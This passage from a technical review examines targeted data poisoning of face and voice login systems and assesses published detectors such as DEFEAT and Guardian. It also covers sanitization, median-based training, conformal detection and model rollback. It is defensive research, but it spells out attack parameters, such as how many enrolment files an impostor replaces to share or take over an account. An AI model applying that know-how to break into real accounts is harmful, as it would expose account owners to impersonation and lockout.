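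Replacing half of the samples suits an impersonator when the system averages them, because the system then accepts both people. In the earlier FaceNet example, two strangers' embeddings are about 1.41 apart, and the system accepts a sample within 0.959 of the centroid. With three of ten photos replaced, the centroid is 0.42 from the victim's typical photo and 0.99 from the attacker's, so only the victim gets in. With four, five or six replaced, both get in. With seven or more, only the attacker does.

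An attacker who wants a lockout should therefore replace more than half of the files, but none of the four studies tested this. Cole and colleagues replaced only five because replacing more would lower recognition accuracy and might alert the site. With five files replaced, the victim in the example can still log in, but her typical photo is 0.71 from the centroid, so she has lost about three quarters of her margin.

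### A detector for mixed faces

Cole and colleagues' detector, DEFEAT, looks for signs that one account contains two people's faces. A neural network takes the embeddings of two photos from the same account and estimates the probability of an attack. A nearest-neighbour classifier then combines this estimate with simpler measurements, such as the greatest distance between any two of the account's photos. DEFEAT was right more than 90% of the time, and more than 99% when the attacker had replaced close to half of the photos.

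The detector wrongly flagged between 0% and 1.11% of clean photos. But a site has to make decisions about whole accounts. If it suspended every account with at least one flagged photo out of ten, and the errors were independent, an error rate of 1.11% per photo would lead it to suspend 10.6% of clean accounts.

The test may also have been too easy, because Cole and colleagues seem to have trained DEFEAT on ten photos of each person and tested it on other photos of the same people. DEFEAT could therefore have learned to recognise the victims instead of learning how a mixed account differs from a clean one. Recognising those victims would not help with a user it was not trained on.

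### Guardian and the voice experiments

Li, Baird and Lin (2022), in *Defend Data Poisoning Attacks on Voice Authentication*, applied the attack to voice and appear to have tested their detector on new speakers. Each account had ten recordings, and the attacker replaced five of them in 5% of accounts. In the main test, the attacker had also put their voice into 5% of the accounts used to train the voice network. On LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, this extra step raised the share of victims' accounts that attackers got into only slightly, from 88.0% to 89.5%.

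The detector, Guardian, interleaves the embeddings of two recordings in a grid of 32 by 32 numbers, so that a convolutional network can compare them row by row. It does this for ten random pairs per account, and a nearest-neighbour classifier uses the ten results to decide whether the account was attacked. Because attacked accounts are rare, Li and colleagues trained several copies of the voice network with different victims, which gave Guardian's training data one attacked account for every five clean ones.

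| Detector and data | Attacked accounts caught | Clean accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian, LibriSpeech | 95.2% | 5.7% |
| Guardian, LibriSpeech, voice network not poisoned | 98.1% | 3.1% |
| Guardian, VoxCeleb (noisier recordings) | 83.1% | 13.5% |
| Guardian, LibriSpeech, without the extra attacked accounts | 26.6% | 0.6% |
| Fully connected network, similar to DEFEAT | 80.4% | 37.0% |
| SVM outlier detector | 75.4% | 46.8% |
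| Nearest-neighbour outlier detector | 58.3% | 48.3% |

The last three rows show other methods on the LibriSpeech data. The network similar to DEFEAT flagged more than a third of clean accounts, which is another reason to doubt that DEFEAT's low rate would hold elsewhere. Guardian did worse on VoxCeleb, where the voice network was less accurate. People who record in noisy places may therefore face more suspensions as well as more ordinary rejections.

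Li and colleagues want the service to suspend a flagged registration while a human expert investigates. If attackers tamper with one new account in 1,000, Guardian would raise about 95 correct alarms and 5,700 false ones per 100,000 registrations. Trained without the extra attacked accounts, it would raise only about 600 false alarms but catch 27 of the 100 attacks.

Guardian also missed 86% of accounts in which half of the recordings were synthetic copies of the victim's voice. Li and colleagues recommend running an existing fake-voice detector before Guardian. In their test, that detector flagged 5.9% of clean accounts. If the two make independent mistakes, together they would flag about 11% of clean accounts.

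### Fewer attacked accounts in training

In *Securing Voice Authentication Applications Against Targeted Data Poisoning*, Mohammadi, Sood and colleagues (2024) trained a similar convolutional network on data in which attackers had tampered with only 5% of accounts, a rate they consider more realistic. They used 2,334 LibriSpeech speakers with ten recordings each and replaced five of each victim's recordings. The network alone caught 92% of attacks. When a nearest-neighbour classifier combined ten results into a verdict on each account, the system caught only 68%.

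They also rebuilt Guardian for comparison. It caught 36% to 48% of attacked accounts, far below the 95% that Li and colleagues reported. The rebuilt version may have lacked the extra attacked accounts, and Guardian also did badly without them in the original study.

The system caught 99% of attacked accounts when about two people carried out all the attacks, but 68% when there were more than 100 attackers. With two attackers, the same voices appeared in dozens of accounts, so the system may have just learned to recognise those voices, which would be little use against a new attacker.

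The study reports false-positive rates of 2.2% and 1.0%, and describes the change from the higher to the lower as an increase. Neither rate fits its other results for accounts, which are 79% accuracy, 68% recall (the share of attacks caught) and a 74% F1 score (a combination of recall and the share of alarms that are correct). Together, these three figures imply that about 44% of the tested accounts were attacked and that the system flagged about 12% of the clean ones. The researchers balanced their data with artificial examples of attacked accounts, which may explain the 44%. If only 5% of the accounts were attacked, the same accuracy and recall would mean that the system flagged about 20% of the clean ones.

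### A defence against two attacks at once

In *Mitigating Backdoor Triggered and Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks in Voice Authentication Systems*, Mohammadi, Sood and colleagues (2025) combined file replacement with a backdoor. In 5% of accounts, the attacker replaced half of the ten recordings. In another 5%, all ten recordings contained a trigger made up of a raised pitch and a short high tone.

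The defence first checks each recording's pitch and high-frequency energy for the trigger. A convolutional network then classifies the recordings as legitimate, attacked or triggered, and a majority vote decides the result for the account. The network caught 95% of the replacement attacks on LibriSpeech and 94% on VoxCeleb. It misclassified 2% of legitimate cases on LibriSpeech and 5% on VoxCeleb. Of the cases it labelled as attacked, 76% on LibriSpeech and 68% on VoxCeleb had been attacked.

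These percentages probably don't describe whole accounts. The VoxCeleb test set had 204 accounts, so about ten should have contained replaced files, and no whole number out of ten gives 94%. The researchers may have counted pairs of recordings instead.

On VoxCeleb, the trigger check passed 852 legitimate accounts, wrongly flagged 28 and deferred 59 accounts for manual inspection. On LibriSpeech, it passed 1,966, wrongly flagged 30 and deferred 112. Most of the deferred accounts were legitimate, so about 9% of clean VoxCeleb users and 7% of clean LibriSpeech users would be flagged or have to wait for inspection. If the network then misclassified 5% of the remaining VoxCeleb users and 2% of the remaining LibriSpeech users, the totals would be about 14% and 9%.

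The check's published decision rule is evidently reversed, since it classifies an account as legitimate when the share of triggered recordings is high. An operator should correct the rule before using the check.

### After the alarm

Cole and colleagues expect a human expert to check whether a flagged user's photos show one person. But they also point out that many services store only facial features, to protect privacy. Such a service would have to keep the original photos until the expert had checked them.

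Correctly detecting poisoning doesn't identify which files to delete. DEFEAT's training labels both the victim's and the attacker's photos as infected, and Guardian classifies the account as a whole. A service could group similar files and keep the larger group, but if five of ten files came from each person, the groups would be the same size. If seven came from the attacker, the service would delete the owner's three and lock her out completely. Asking the user to enrol again is safer, provided that she can prove her identity in another way and the attacker doesn't also control the new connection.

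### Cleaning labels with nearest neighbours

An operator can also use nearest-neighbour methods to look for wrong labels in a larger collection, such as the impostor samples used to train a per-user classifier. For each sample, the operator finds the k most similar samples. If most of them have a different label, the operator deletes or relabels the sample.

Suppose a user has ten genuine samples and an attacker plants two similar ones labelled as an impostor's. With k = 5, a planted sample has at most one other planted sample among its neighbours, so the method deletes both and keeps all ten genuine samples. If the attacker instead plants 25 samples and they mix evenly with the genuine ones, most neighbours of a typical genuine sample carry the impostor label. The method would then delete about nine of the ten genuine samples and keep most of the planted ones.

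This worked example illustrates how cleaning could cause the false rejections it is meant to prevent. An operator can reduce this risk by limiting how many samples each account contributes and by never deleting samples from a supervised enrolment.

Attackers can also place poisoned samples close to clean samples with the same label, so that a nearest-neighbour defence misses them. *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) describes this problem and proposes searching for abnormal samples separately in each subgroup of each class.

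### Rare samples that look like poison

Other cleaning methods give every sample an anomaly score, remove the samples with the highest scores and train on the rest. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) describes several such scores, including a sample's distance from the centre of its class and how poorly a model trained on all the data fits it. The rationale, according to Cinà and colleagues, is that poisoned samples must differ from the rest of the training data to be effective.

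But genuine samples can also differ from the rest, especially if the system already finds their owner hard to recognise. Suppose 950 users have samples that vary around their own average with a standard deviation of 0.10, while for another 50 users it is 0.20. If an operator deletes the 5% of all samples that lie furthest from their owner's average, the 950 users lose just under 4% of their samples and the other 50 lose about 30%. The system then learns little about how those 50 people look or sound on an unusual day, and may reject them more often on such days.

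*Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured a similar effect outside authentication, using pictures of birds and of celebrities' faces. The task for the faces was to recognise blond hair, and blond men were the rarest group. One defence removed samples that affected training in an unusual way. In one comparison, accuracy for the worst-served group was 55% when minority samples were kept and 41% when they were removed.

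Giving hard samples more weight can help the attacker. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested two methods that try to find and amplify samples from rare groups. They picked out 93% to 97% of samples from the rarest group, but also 98% to 100% of the poisoned ones. In one case, the attack's success rate rose from 0% to more than 97%. Combining these methods with a poisoning defence did not remove the conflict between amplifying rare groups and stopping poisoned samples.

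An operator who can't tell a rare sample from a malicious one needs other evidence, such as a record of who supervised the enrolment.

### Limiting each sample's influence

Robust training keeps suspicious samples but limits how far they can move the model, for example by using a median instead of an average. In the earlier nearest-mean example, 25 extreme samples added to 100 true impostor samples raised the user's false rejection rate (FRR) from 2.3% to 21%. If the classifier used the median of the impostor samples, the boundary would move only from 1 to about 1.08, and the FRR would rise to about 3.3%. Making the planted samples more extreme would have no further effect.

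A median also ignores genuine samples that are in the minority. Suppose a user wears glasses in three of her ten enrolment photos, and glasses move her samples by 1 unit. An average template lies 0.3 from her usual face and 0.7 from her face with glasses, so a system with an acceptance radius of 0.8 accepts both. A median template stays at her usual face, so the same system rejects her whenever she wears glasses. A median also can't protect an account if half of its samples come from an attacker.

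Differentially private training of neural networks limits the effect of each example, usually by capping its contribution to every training step and adding random noise. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, note that this method currently produces less accurate models. In a biometric system, some of the lost accuracy could appear as false rejections, but no study seems to have measured this on poisoned enrolment data.

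### Detection with a statistical guarantee

Esfandiari and colleagues propose a detector that requires some training data known to be clean. The operator trains one model on the clean data and another on the suspect data. For each new image, conformal prediction produces a set of plausible labels from each model. Each set omits the correct label at most a fraction ε of the time. The detector flags the image if the two sets have no label in common.

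The test is guaranteed to detect attacks that are effective by the paper's definition. In such an attack, the poisoned model's set of plausible labels contains only the attacker's label, and the clean model's set excludes it, so the two sets can't overlap. If the suspect data are clean and independent of the reference data, both sets contain the right label with a probability of at least (1 − ε)². The test therefore flags at most 1 − (1 − ε)² of clean images by chance, which is 9.75% when ε is 5%.

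The measured false alarm rates were much lower, between 0% and 1.6% for visible triggers on small pictures of everyday objects and traffic signs. For a subtler attack, the test wrongly flagged 3% of clean images and missed 9% of attacks. Very light poisoning was harder to detect. When the researchers altered only 0.002% of the object pictures, the attack worked 69% of the time and the test missed about 48% of poisoned images.

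The guarantee would need further work before it could protect a biometric login. It covers attacks that alter existing samples to plant a trigger, but not attacks that add new samples, which somebody could do by opening an account. It also assumes a fixed list of labels, whereas a login service keeps enrolling new people. The service would also need a source of clean reference data, perhaps users who enrolled under supervision.

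### A rule for accepting a defence

An operator could decide whether to adopt a defence by running the system on clean and on poisoned data, each with and without the defence. Nobody appears to have tested the rule proposed here as a whole. Its limits are examples, and an operator should set its own before seeing the results.

| Requirement | Example limit | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate (FAR), clean and poisoned data | At most 0.1% with the defence | The four studies measured attacks and detection, but not the FAR after cleaning |
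| FRR of the worst-served tenth of users, clean data | At most 1 percentage point higher with the defence | Not tested |
| Victims' FRR, poisoned data | At most half as high with the defence | Not tested |
| Clean accounts flagged | At most 0.5% | Li and colleagues measured 3.1% to 13.5% for the full Guardian system |

The FRR has to include people whose registration the service suspends. If a defence flags 5.7% of clean users and the system rejects the others 2% of the time, the FRR over everyone who tried to enrol is 7.6%. Leaving out the suspended users would make the defence look harmless, and could even make the FRR appear to improve, because the defence may flag the people whom the system would have recognised worst.

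A tester should use one set of genuine attempts on the undefended system to identify the tenth of users rejected most often, then measure their false rejection rate on another set. Otherwise, users who were just unlucky in the first set would seem to improve with any defence. To show with 95% confidence that the defence flags fewer than 0.5% of clean accounts, the tester needs to check about 600 clean accounts and find none flagged. Cole and colleagues had only about 50 to 70 clean users in each dataset.

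Even a defence that flags more clean accounts might reduce false rejections overall if reviews are quick. Suppose an attack raises a victim's FRR from 2% to 60% and nobody repairs the account for 30 days. A detector with Guardian's rates on LibriSpeech catches 95.2% of attacked accounts and flags 5.7% of clean ones, and a suspended user can't log in until a reviewer restores the account. The defence then reduces total false rejections if more than about one account in 280 is attacked when reviews take a day, or about one in 27 when they take a week.

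### Rolling out a defence and restoring an earlier model

After a defence passes the laboratory test, the operator can first run it without acting on its alarms and have reviewers check a sample of the accounts it flags. This shows, before anyone loses access, how many real customers the defence would suspend. The operator can then switch it on for a small share of new accounts and compare their FRR with that of the rest.

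Poison can get in each time the model is retrained, so the operator should also keep some verified genuine samples from every user out of training. Suppose there are three per user, and the operator investigates anyone whose three samples all passed on the old model but fail on the new one. If attempts are independent, a user with an FRR of 2% has a less than one in 100,000 chance of failing all three. A victim with an FRR of 90% has a 73% chance, but one with an FRR of 60% has only a 22% chance. The check would therefore detect most of the complete lockouts but miss many partial ones.

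If the new model fails the check, the operator can go back to a saved earlier one. Researchers have tested restoring single templates, but apparently not a whole biometric model after poisoning. The operator would have to restore the acceptance threshold and everyone's templates along with the network, because embeddings from two separately trained networks are generally not comparable. Restoring only the network could make the system reject nearly all genuine users.

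People who enrolled after the operator saved the old network have no template from it. The operator can compute one if the service still has their original photos or recordings, but keeping those creates a privacy risk. Without the originals, these users have to enrol again. Like saved templates, the saved network must date from before the attack.
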